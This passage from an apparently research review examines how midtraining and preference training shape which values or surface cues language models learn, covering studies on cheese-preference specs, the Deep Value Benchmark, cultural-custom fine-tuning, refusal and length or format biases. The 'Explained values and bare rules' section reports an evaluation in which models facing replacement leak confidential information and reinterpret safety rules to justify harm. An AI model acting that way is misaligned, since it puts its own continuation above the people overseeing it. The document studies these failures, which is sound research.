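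Simplicity matters, on their account, because simple solutions are more abundant. They rely on an earlier theoretical result about the probability that randomly chosen parameters will make a network compute a function $f$ with complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $a$ is a positive constant, and neither $a$ nor $b$ depends on $f$. Complex functions therefore correspond to a very small share of the parameter settings, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. To check this, the researchers took networks that relied on a particular cue, shifted their parameters by varying amounts, and retrained them on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew.

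The evidence for abundance is less consistent than the evidence for a preference. Solutions based on shape withstood larger shifts than those based on size, although size was the simpler cue and was preferred more often. The complexity estimate also comes from one of the network types whose preferences it is meant to explain, so it partly measures what is easy for that network. The two other types did show the same order of preference.

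By analogy, a language model might find custom easier to learn than protection. It may recognise the customary response just by detecting a phrase such as "call the duty nurse", but recognising the protective one requires taking account of the injury and of who is available to help. However, Scimeca and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned many concepts from text before it sees a preference pair. An idea that would take a long program to define may be readily available in the model's internal features, so simplicity has to be judged relative to what the model already represents.

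### Giving the model a reason in advance

The most direct evidence on earlier training comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026). They started from the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things.

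The researchers generated varied documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They call this stage *midtraining* because it falls between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. These conversations were consistent with either value, or with no wider value at all.

The two models nevertheless generalised differently. The model midtrained on affordability preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the model midtrained on America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, Li and colleagues gave other midtrained models general instruction tuning without the cheese conversations. These models showed the relevant value less than models that received both the midtraining and the cheese conversations.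 The results cover four training runs with different random seeds.

This fine-tuning was supervised and used no preference pairs, so the experiment shows how earlier training can resolve an ambiguity in demonstrations, but not that DPO would resolve it the same way.

The control also leaves a simpler possibility partly open. Documents praising American things may make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese later. To show that the documents change how the model interprets the cheese data, one needs to compare the effect of cheese fine-tuning with and without them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made this comparison. If $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value, the quantity of interest is

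$$\big(T_{\text{documents + cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

A positive result means that the cheese conversations strengthen the value more in a model already trained on documents that explain the reason for them. Baines and colleagues measured this for both values in six models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their Llama model showed an effect of 0.16 for America but none for affordability. In three other models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. The replication suggests that the effect is small and varies from model to model, but it does not overturn the original finding, because it used one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the data and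 scoring.

Baines and colleagues found a much larger effect in an invented setting where a model acts as a clerk assigning crews to trading voyages. They midtrained one version of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who follow a charter of rules on qualifications and fair turns, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both versions were then given 8,192 example assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the most profitable. When the two criteria later called for different crews, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time.

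The invented world helps here because the model had no earlier preferences about the charter. The amount of text was also large, at 190 million tokens (pieces of words), and some of the charter documents included worked examples of clerks making decisions. The smallest model tested, with about 4 billion parameters, did not respond to midtraining at any dose. Conflicting examples in just 2% of the fine-tuning data were enough to overturn the larger model's preference.

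### Explained values and bare rules

Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining can affect more serious behaviour. In their evaluation, the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations of one question and one answer. A model could fit this data by learning to give approved answers in conversation, or by learning the principle behind those answers.

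The researchers wrote a spec that explained, among other things, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Midtraining on this spec and then fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written-out reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Baines and colleagues re-evaluated the released models and obtained similar figures, with 3% and 11% for the combined method.

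The advantage is therefore large in one model and modest in the other. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, midtraining helped most at the lower end. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero harmful actions without midtraining, so the evaluation could not distinguish the methods beyond that point.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the two stages to a larger commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers reported that the second stage, fine-tuning on conversations, effectively instilled traits that also appeared in unfamiliar situations. The demonstrations therefore contribute to generalisation too, so a good final score does not by itself show what the documents added.

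In a further comparison relevant to the difference between a convention and its purpose, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training text. Explaining the values and adding subrules each reduced harmful behaviour compared with the rules alone.

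The explanations did more than subrules to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this occurred in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explained values. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. In the care-home example, a document explaining that staff call the duty nurse to get help quickly would give the model grounds to call an ambulance when the nurse doesn't answer. A list of subrules would help only if its writer had thought of that case. The agentic results fit this reasoning, but they also show that longer lists of rules can work fairly well.

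### The training method can change the outcome

A model can learn different concepts from the same documents and ambiguous tasks, depending on the training method. In the voyage experiment, Baines and colleagues trained Gemma-4-26B-A4B with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for choosing the right crew. After supervised fine-tuning, the model midtrained on the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models chose the more profitable crew in a small majority of cases.

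A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter's phrases and then chose the more profitable crew anyway, so it had not simply forgotten the charter. The researchers could not tell whether it had failed to recall some of the rules or had disregarded them. Either way, a model's ability to describe a value is poor evidence that the model will act on it.

Preference methods also differ from one another. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. The study used these stances to measure the models' values, but the measure is crude because opposing immigration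 for economic reasons counts the same as opposing it for cultural reasons.

Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

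Preference training on two popular datasets changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which slightly understates it, since support on climate change rose by 0.20 under one method and 0.27 under another. They argue that the drift is small because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually express the same stance and differ in style or tone. Such pairs contain almost no information about the value, so the model mostly keeps the stance it acquired earlier. If the developer intended the pairs to teach a value, the model would have only surface cues to learn.

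To give the methods something to learn, the researchers created 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained one set of models with the supporting response as the chosen one and another set with the labels reversed. They applied three methods to the same pairs:

- PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, left the smaller Llama model's stance on immigration almost unchanged under either labelling.
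- DPO raised support by 0.53 when the supporting response was chosen. When the opposing response was chosen, it moved the model only part of the way, and opposition did not become the dominant stance.
- SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and adjusts for length, raised support by 0.15 when the supporting response was chosen.

The KL penalty probably explains PPO's small effect, because the model changed more when the researchers weakened the penalty. For DPO, they suggest that the training signal is strongest when the model already gives the chosen response a high probability. A simpler explanation is that every pair starts with the same weight in the DPO loss, but the same increase in log-odds raises the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a stance raises its probability from 30% to 76%, but only from 5% to 28%. A model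 can therefore learn equally from pairs that favour a common stance and pairs that favour a rare one, yet appear to have learned less from the rare-stance pairs.

The preference pairs in *Value Drifts* set one stance directly against its opposite, so they do not test which of two coinciding concepts a preference method will learn. The paper does show that preference training can leave much of the earlier model unchanged, which matters most when the pairs do not determine which concept is learned. Testing this choice directly requires pairs that first combine a value with a style and then separate them, as in the Deep Value Benchmark.

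### Narrow and broad concepts

Sometimes the two concepts that fit the data are a narrow one and a broader one that includes it. In one version of the voyage experiment, the example assignments demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, so a model could learn to follow the whole charter or only those five rules. After midtraining on the whole charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of these two rules in the midtraining documents with general descriptions.

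In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made models less likely to use the rest. GLM-4.5-Air applied the undemonstrated rules in 75% of test cases after midtraining on the full set of documents, but in only 50% after the larger amount of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples omitted these rules but never contradicted them, and the model still moved towards the narrower pattern in the examples.

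An experiment on compassion gave the opposite result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents that associated concern for animal welfare with good outcomes and with helpful AI systems. The documents did not mention humans, so the model could have fitted them by learning to favour animals in particular. But it also scored higher on a test of compassion towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density ($p = 0.007$).

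The documents' wording may have made the broader concept easier to learn, because they repeatedly used phrases such as "sentient beings" and "welfare considerations", which apply to people as well as animals. These phrases would have increased the availability of general compassion, and pretraining had presumably already linked compassion for animals with compassion for people. The experiment shows that a model can generalise from a narrow set of cases to a broad value, but not that it would do so if the documents mentioned only particular animals.

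The measurement has other weaknesses. The human compassion test was short, and some of its questions were about power-seeking rather than compassion. Both models sometimes gave incoherent answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that the two sets of documents may have had different effects on the models' general ability to answer questions. They also did not correct their results for the number of comparisons they made.

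Further training weakened part of the effect. On a separate test of compassion towards animals, the model trained on documents initially scored 77%, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers about animals. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. The document-trained model had lost its lead, though it had also seen far more text about compassion. After 5,000 examples, it still had an 11-point advantage over the urban-density control on animal compassion. Its advantage on human compassion also survived instruction tuning ($p = 0.009$), so the broader generalisation persisted.

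## Experiments that separate a value from the style or convention that accompanies it

Researchers give a model examples in which a value and a cue always occur together, then test it on examples where the two lead to different answers to see which one it uses.

The Deep Value Benchmark of Ashkinaze and colleagues carries out both steps within a prompt. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two values and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two styles, the design is:

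$$\text{examples: } (v_1, s_1) \succ (v_2, s_2) \qquad\qquad \text{test: } (v_1, s_2) \text{ or } (v_2, s_1)?$$

The score is the share of test questions where the model predicts the user will choose the first option, which keeps the value and gives up the style. Both options serve some value, so the model has to infer which value the user puts first. In a care-home conflict pair, by contrast, one response fails to protect the resident.

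### How the Deep Value Benchmark works

The benchmark covers 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as justice, fidelity and not doing harm, and five come from Schwartz's theory of basic values. GPT-4o proposed the styles as pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. Crowdworkers rated the 38 distinct proposals on how shallow they seemed, whether people would think one side better, and how widely they applied. Ashkinaze and colleagues kept the best 20.

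The raters distinguished values from styles, but not sharply. On a scale from −2 (deep value) to +2 (shallow preference), the values averaged −0.98 and all the proposed styles averaged 0.34. With only the 20 selected styles included, the raters put values and styles on the correct side of the midpoint about 90% of the time, excluding answers at the midpoint.

Each question is a choice between two AI tools in one of eight fields, such as healthcare or law. In one example, a user needs a tool to review contracts. The first tool adapts to its user and tries to limit harm to the people involved, but may leave past mistakes uncorrected. The second uses fixed methods and corrects past mistakes, but does not adapt when the user's needs change. The values are avoiding harm and making amends, and the styles are adaptive and static behaviour.

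The researchers sampled 50 combinations of values and styles for each field, 400 in total. For each combination, they wrote prompts with 5, 20 and 40 examples and paired each with 10 test questions, making 12,000 prompts.

Two further checks tested the wording of the options. In the first, people were told which value a user preferred and predicted the user's choice, picking the intended option in 91% of 200 trials. In the second, they were told which combinations of value and style the two options represented and matched them correctly in 98% of 210 trials. The models had a different task, which was to infer from examples what the user cared about, so the 91% is not comparable with their results.

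### What the models did

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave about 105,000 usable answers. They followed the value in 30% of them, and every model scored below 50%. In a follow-up experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before answering, or told them explicitly to follow the deeper value:

| Model | Plain question | Told to follow the value | Written reasoning first |
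|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |

Larger models did no better overall. The smaller model followed the value more often in three of five same-family comparisons, and the average gap was 7 percentage points. Written reasoning lowered the overall rate to 25%, apparently because the models' reasoning often focused on the styles. Explicit instruction raised it only to 33%. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how current systems would score.

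How often models followed a value varied more by value than by field or number of examples. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%, while fidelity and self-improvement had the lowest rates. In an exploratory analysis, models were more likely to follow values that they rated as distinctive and unpopular. The benchmark tests whether a model follows styles of behaviour instead of values. It does not test whether a model mistakes a convention for a value, because it counts tradition and conformity as values.

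### What the examples leave open

The examples do not say which reading the user intends. Suppose a model considers two explanations of the examples $D$: either the user chooses by value ($H_v$) or the user chooses by style ($H_s$). By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H_v \mid D)}{P(H_s \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_v)}{P(D \mid H_s)} \cdot \frac{P(H_v)}{P(H_s)}$$

Both explanations predict every choice in the examples, so the first ratio on the right is 1 however many examples the prompt contains. The odds therefore do not change, and a careful reasoner would answer from its earlier beliefs about users. The results fit this account, since the rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with either 20 or 40. If people choose software for its manner more often than for its ethics, a rate of 30% might be a sensible prediction. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always reasonable,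 and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

The result with explicit instruction is harder to excuse, because the instruction removes the ambiguity. Ashkinaze and colleagues also gave the two wording checks to language models, which did well when the prompt named the values. The models therefore seem to struggle to work out which value a set of choices has in common. The wording of the options may add to this difficulty, since each option in the contract example opens with the style and mentions the value afterwards.

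The benchmark also involves no training, so the account of how a preference loss gives weight to a cue does not apply. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that their results reveal tendencies the models acquired from earlier training data, and they leave open whether fine-tuning would teach a model to follow the value. Midtraining on an explanatory document is one way to change such tendencies.

In another experiment without training, *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a small Gemma model as a newcomer in a group of agents discussing difficult exam questions. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages obeyed an unstated rule, such as including a particular symbol. Otherwise they replied "No response." A separate module, sometimes run by a stronger model, studied past discussions to find out which feature mattered and edited the newcomer's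 messages to fit the rule.

In one version, the other agents also had harmless habits that nobody enforced, such as using a triangle or the invented word "velmish". The modules usually copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the habits most. One module's summary of what it had learned listed the symbol and the habits as equally compulsory.

Copying everything is a reasonable precaution when it does no harm, and it doesn't require choosing between the two features, as a test question in the Deep Value Benchmark does. But the newcomer could have dropped a habit to see whether the others still replied. Comparing accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but didn't end it, and it continued when Wynn and colleagues penalised it. A lack of information in the examples therefore doesn't fully explain the failure.

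### Moral Stories puts the norm and its purpose in the same response

For conventions, the most relevant DPO experiment uses data from Moral Stories, a collection of short English stories about social norms. Each story gives a norm, a situation, the main character's intention, an action that follows the norm and one that breaks it, and the consequence of each action. In *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) translated the 12,000 stories into French and adapted them to French life. In one story, the norm is that ignoring a parent's phone calls is hurtful. Todd's parents call while he is with friends and wants to go to a bar. He either answers and promises to call back, which reassures them, or ignores the call, which leaves them worried.

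The researchers used DPO to train Mistral's 7-billion-parameter base model on pairs of the two actions. For one set of models the moral action was the chosen response and the other action the rejected one, and for another set the labels were reversed. They measured the effect on 3,500 other stories by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. With 84 pairs the preference had visibly shifted, and with 840 the model favoured the trained kind of action almost every time. Training worked in both directions, and somewhat more easily in English than in French.

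This success does not show what the model learned, because several rules would lead to the same choice. In Todd's story, answering the phone obeys the stated norm, spares his parents worry, and is more polite than the alternative. Its English description is also longer, at 22 words against 17. A model that had learned any one of these features could do well on held-out stories if that feature accompanied the moral action as reliably there as in training.

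Leteno and colleagues' checks suggest that the norm and people's moral judgement coincide closely. Four French annotators reviewed 500 stories, and a majority disagreed with the label on only 1% of the moral actions and 4.2% of the immoral ones. That is good for a dataset of shared norms, but it leaves few stories in which following the norm is wrong. The label is also often predictable from the action's wording. A small classifier trained to label sentences containing an action as moral or immoral was right 83% of the time on stories where Mistral's English and French choices agreed.

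Perplexity can also be a poor guide to which action a model would recommend. Before any DPO, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral gave the moral action the lower perplexity in only 46% of the English stories and 49% of the French ones. When asked directly which action to choose, with the norm stated, it chose the moral one 94% of the time in English and 84% in French. The near-even perplexity results therefore reflect how probable two fluent sentences are under the model. DPO works directly on such probabilities, so a shift in perplexity after 84 pairs does not mean that the model's advice changed as quickly.

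To separate the norm from its purpose, the test would need stories in which following the norm does harm, though the training pairs could stay as they are. For example, Todd's parents might ring while he is driving on a motorway without a hands-free phone. A model that had learned to follow the stated norm would favour answering, while one that had learned to avoid harm would favour letting the phone ring until he can stop.

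There appears to be no published DPO or RLHF experiment in which the training pairs confound a value with a social norm and the test pairs separate the two. The idea that preference training can teach a model a custom instead of the custom's purpose therefore rests on the theory of the training loss, experiments with other cues, and related results from supervised fine-tuning.

### Models that learned to defend custom against everyone

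The closest of those related results is in *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026). They wanted models to give correct advice about local customs even when the prompt contains a false claim. Their benchmark has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, based on a published guide to social customs. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is to open it later, but the prompt may state that people there open gifts immediately.

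Untrained models usually followed a false claim in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave advice in line with the documented custom in 58% of cases when the prompt named only the country, but in 18% when the prompt also contained a false claim. The models still had the relevant knowledge. In the cases that Llama could answer from the country alone, it gave the correct advice 26% of the time when the claim was present. This rose to 89% when Arif and colleagues blocked its answer from drawing on the claim's words inside the network. For Gemma-3-12B, the same intervention raised the rate from 18% to 86%. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when it has the right concept, because it gives more weight to something else.

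How much weight the models gave the same false claim depended heavily on how it was presented. When the prompt attributed the claim to a guide to local customs, all three models gave the right advice in less than 8% of cases. When the user added a doubt about the claim, the rates rose to between 43% and 91%.

To correct this, Arif and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA adapters (small added sets of weights) on about 6,000 scenarios. Some prompts contained a false claim, which the target answer politely corrected before giving the documented custom. The training used no rejected responses or preference loss, so it is not evidence about DPO.

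The researchers then tested the models on a different kind of sentence, in which a person in the scenario makes an unusual request. For example, a host might ask a guest to keep their shoes on. Such a request is not a claim about the country, and the considerate advice is to follow it.

| Model | Correct advice despite a false claim, before → after training | Advice follows a genuine request, before → after training |
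|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% → 85.4% | 74.9% → 25.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.8% → 87.6% | 83.7% → 36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 40.8% → 92.4% | 84.1% → 21.0% |

The models had become much better at correcting false claims and much worse at respecting people's wishes. This could happen because every answer in the training data recommended the documented custom, whether the prompt stated a true norm, a false one or none at all. Two rules fit these examples equally well: "correct false claims about a country" and "recommend the custom whenever the prompt suggests something else". The rules give different advice only when a departure from custom is legitimate, and the data contained no such case.

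A comparison in the same study supports this explanation. Another version of Llama, trained on the same customs but only with prompts that named the country, still followed 71.9% of requests, close to the untrained model's rate. Learning the customs did little harm by itself. The damage came with the wider set of prompts, which included the false claims and so taught the model to resist information in its prompts.

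Arif and colleagues then added 4,491 examples of genuine requests to Llama's training data. The new model followed all 500 test requests and also mentioned the usual custom in 99% of its answers. Its rate of correct advice despite false claims fell only slightly, from 85.4% to 82.7%. The request examples serve as conflict pairs because recommending the custom is the wrong response to them.

A perfect score on requests does not show that Llama understands when a wish should override a custom. All the requests are genuine and share a recognisable form, in which a named person asks for something, so a model could satisfy both kinds of training example by resisting general statements about custom and obeying anything phrased as a request. Arif and colleagues did not test false claims disguised as requests, and they trained this version for Llama only. As a side effect, agreement with the documented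 custom despite a contrary claim fell from 80.4% to 66.6% on prompts that named no country. They count this as a drawback, though without a country the model has little basis for calling the claim false.

### Refusal as a common factor in measured values

Refusing a request in the standard way is also a convention, and it can distort the measurement of values as well as their learning. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examines Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with every training stage available for study. Each of the 43,960 test questions sets two of 265 values against each other. For every question, Claude 4 Opus wrote sample responses ranging from strong opposition to strong support for each value. A judge model uses these samples to place Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher position wins. A Bradley-Terry model then ranks the values from these pairwise results.

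Many of the sample responses that most strongly supported a value were refusals. For instance, the best way to respect intellectual property was often to decline the request. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most supportive samples that were refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A model that refuses often will therefore appear to hold dozens of protective values, even if it has learned little more than to refuse.

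A second test used milder questions, and none of its sample responses were refusals. Changes in value rankings still followed the old refusal scores, though less closely, so something broader than refusal must connect these values. It could be a general disposition towards caution, or the values may overlap in meaning, as concern for trauma and concern for age-appropriate content do.

Across Olmo's training, safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning, which included explicit safety data, and fell during DPO. At least one change during DPO was plainly harmful, as the model learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

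*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports the same direction of change with different data. The researchers applied DPO using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Across three benchmarks of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 6.8 points in a matched model whose pretraining ended with safety-focused text. The first model's drop ranged from 1.6 points on one benchmark to 15.5 on another.

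Ordinary preference data probably reward full answers more often than refusals. If so, DPO would reduce refusal through the same mean-bias channel that can increase the weight on custom. However, these studies did not vary the cue while holding the value fixed, so they cannot show that the models learned "comply" instead of a better concept that the data also supported. The results may equally reflect what the voters and the data's designers wanted.

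### Predicting a change in values before training

If the average difference between chosen and rejected responses drives these changes, a developer should be able to foresee some of them from the data. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tried this for Olmo's DPO stage. They passed the chosen and rejected responses through the model and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. They then compared the differences with a direction in activation space for each value. Averaged over the $n$ pairs, with $h$ for the activations and $d_v$ for the direction of value $v$, the method amounts to

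$$\text{score}(v) = d_v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(h\big(y_w^{(i)}\big) - h\big(y_l^{(i)}\big)\Big)$$

The average in this formula is $\mu$ from the log-linear model, with the network's activations as features. The score therefore resembles a prediction of the first training step. It doesn't account for how features vary together, which also affects the final result of training.

The predicted order of value changes correlated with the actual order at 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This is a strong result for a method that involves no training, but part of it may be easy to obtain because protective values tend to rise and fall together. A method that detected only whether the data encourage refusal could get much of the order right.

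*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* extends the approach to more models and datasets and describes the results as "somewhat inconclusive". Most predictions were better than chance, and some were better than refusal alone could explain. Activations worked best for DPO, while a separate text-embedding model, which represents only what the responses say, often worked better for supervised fine-tuning. Running the methods on 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests that the signal did not depend on a few unusual examples.

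The measured values also limit how good a prediction can look, because no method can consistently predict noise. The experiment in *may research note* addresses this at the outset. It trains Olmo-2-7B-SFT to prioritise one of nine values at a time and measures the effect on the other eight:

$$M(i,j) = \frac{a(i,j) - a(\varnothing,j)}{1 - a(\varnothing,j)}$$

Here $a(i,j)$ is how often a model trained on value $i$ puts value $j$ first, and $a(\varnothing,j)$ is the rate before that training. If the rate rises from 40% to 70%, that is half the possible increase, so $M$ is 0.5. The experiment first compares these 72 effects with those of four closely related methods, to check that there is a stable pattern to predict.

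Two of the Olmo results show that the average difference between responses doesn't fully predict how training will change a model's values. In one, the researchers trained the model on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed. The differences between responses were equally large in both cases, but the reversed labels changed the model's values more, towards greater refusal. The model had just been through safety-heavy fine-tuning, and it was easier to make it refuse more than to make it refuse less.

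The other result involved preference pairs intended to teach harmlessness. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but DPO made Olmo less safe. The researchers' explanation is that many chosen responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself, and training made these responses more likely as well as increasing their advantage over even worse ones. The log-linear model does not account for this result, because in that model a higher weight on safety would have made every response safer.

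## Length, agreement and format in reward models and trained models

Researchers have measured the surface cues of length, agreement with the user and visual format far more often than any social norm. Length and format are also easy to isolate, because an editor can pad a response or remove its bullet points while barely changing its meaning.

### Changing only the cue

Longer responses are often better, so a reward model that gives them higher scores may be responding to quality rather than length. To separate quality from surface cues, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one cue: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness.

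The method has a language model rewrite a response to add the cue, for example by padding it, and then rewrite the result to remove the cue. The reward model scores only these two rewrites, not the original. Rewriting also changes incidental things such as phrasing, and comparing two rewritten texts keeps those changes from being mistaken for effects of the cue.

With $y_i^+$ for the version that has more of the cue and $y_i$ for the version that has less, the first measure is

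$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+) > r(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

*Skew* is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the cue. The ideal value need not be 50%, since people may find a list easier to read than a paragraph. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per cue. Their second measure, the *miscalibration rate*, is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority. This rate can be high even when the model's skew matches people's. If each prefers the version with more of the cue in half the pairs, they could still disagree about every pair.

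Edits rarely change only the intended feature. In the paper's example, a short sentence says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The padded version is clumsy, but it also mentions jogging, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and cortisol levels, details some readers would want.

The two responses in an edited pair of this kind are nearly equal in quality, so the pair can show that a model uses a cue but not that the cue outweighs quality. To test whether it does, the editor has to add the cue to the worse response, which produces a conflict pair.

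### Length

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that preferred responses were longer on average in all four datasets it examined. In user votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones averaged 160. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

Part of this gap reflects content, because an answer that covers more steps or exceptions needs more words. The gap was smaller in UltraFeedback, at 198 words against 175. GPT-4 scored qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately in that dataset, and the average score determined the label. Zhang and colleagues think this procedure made format and length matter less, though the datasets also differ in prompts and the models that wrote the responses.

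Pairs in which one response is a padded version of the other help estimate how much of the preference for longer responses does not reflect content. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data and three commercial language models acting as judges. They report a 60.1% preference for the padded version. The figure would be near 50% if padding made no difference, so length by itself has a noticeable but limited effect. The commercial judges' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

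Preferred responses can also be longer without being better on the quality that matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares responses to clinical cases and finds that the winning responses were systematically longer. Yet preference was negatively associated with scores for safety-critical qualities, on both short and long case descriptions. The longer responses may have been better in other ways, such as thoroughness, but a reward model fitted to these comparisons would be unlikely to learn to reward safety.

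A language model trained against a reward that favours length can raise its score by writing more, even if the extra text adds nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies of this behaviour, including one by Singhal and colleagues (2023). If a benchmark's judge also favours length, it may score the longer responses as better. For this reason, Ye and colleagues reported both the ordinary win rate and a length-adjusted one when they evaluated their trained models on AlpacaEval 2.

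### Format

Preferred responses are also more likely to contain bold text and lists. In the Chatbot Arena votes, 39% of preferred responses contained a list, compared with 32% of the others. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, 43% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 17% of the others.

To test whether models had learned such differences, Zhang and colleagues removed a given format from responses and compared the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. The table shows results for FsfairX, a reward model, and Zephyr, a language model trained with DPO. Zephyr's score for a response is its implicit reward. The data columns give the percentage of chosen and rejected responses that contain the format.

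| Format | FsfairX's training data: chosen / rejected | FsfairX prefers the format | Zephyr's training data: chosen / rejected | Zephyr prefers the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40 / 1.74 | 95.5% | 3.15 / 2.62 | 37.5% |
| List | 14.99 / 10.77 | 68.5% | 34.52 / 27.88 | 50% |
| Emoji | 0.49 / 0.61 | 15% | 1.08 / 1.00 | 26.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41 / 15.93 | 28.5% | 22.50 / 23.96 | 72% |
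| Link | 2.15 / 1.89 | 64.5% | 3.17 / 2.32 | 58% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58 / 5.19 | 59.5% | 10.94 / 11.73 | 21% |

For all six formats, FsfairX's preference runs in the same direction as the gap in the data, even where that gap is tiny. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's results as consistent with its data too, but the figures support this only for links and affirmative tone. As in the Olmo experiments, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses was an imperfect predictor of what the model learned. FsfairX and Zephyr are single models trained on different data, so the contrast between them is weak evidence about DPO in general. The percentages also record only which version scored higher, so a 95.5% preference for bold text could reflect very small score differences.

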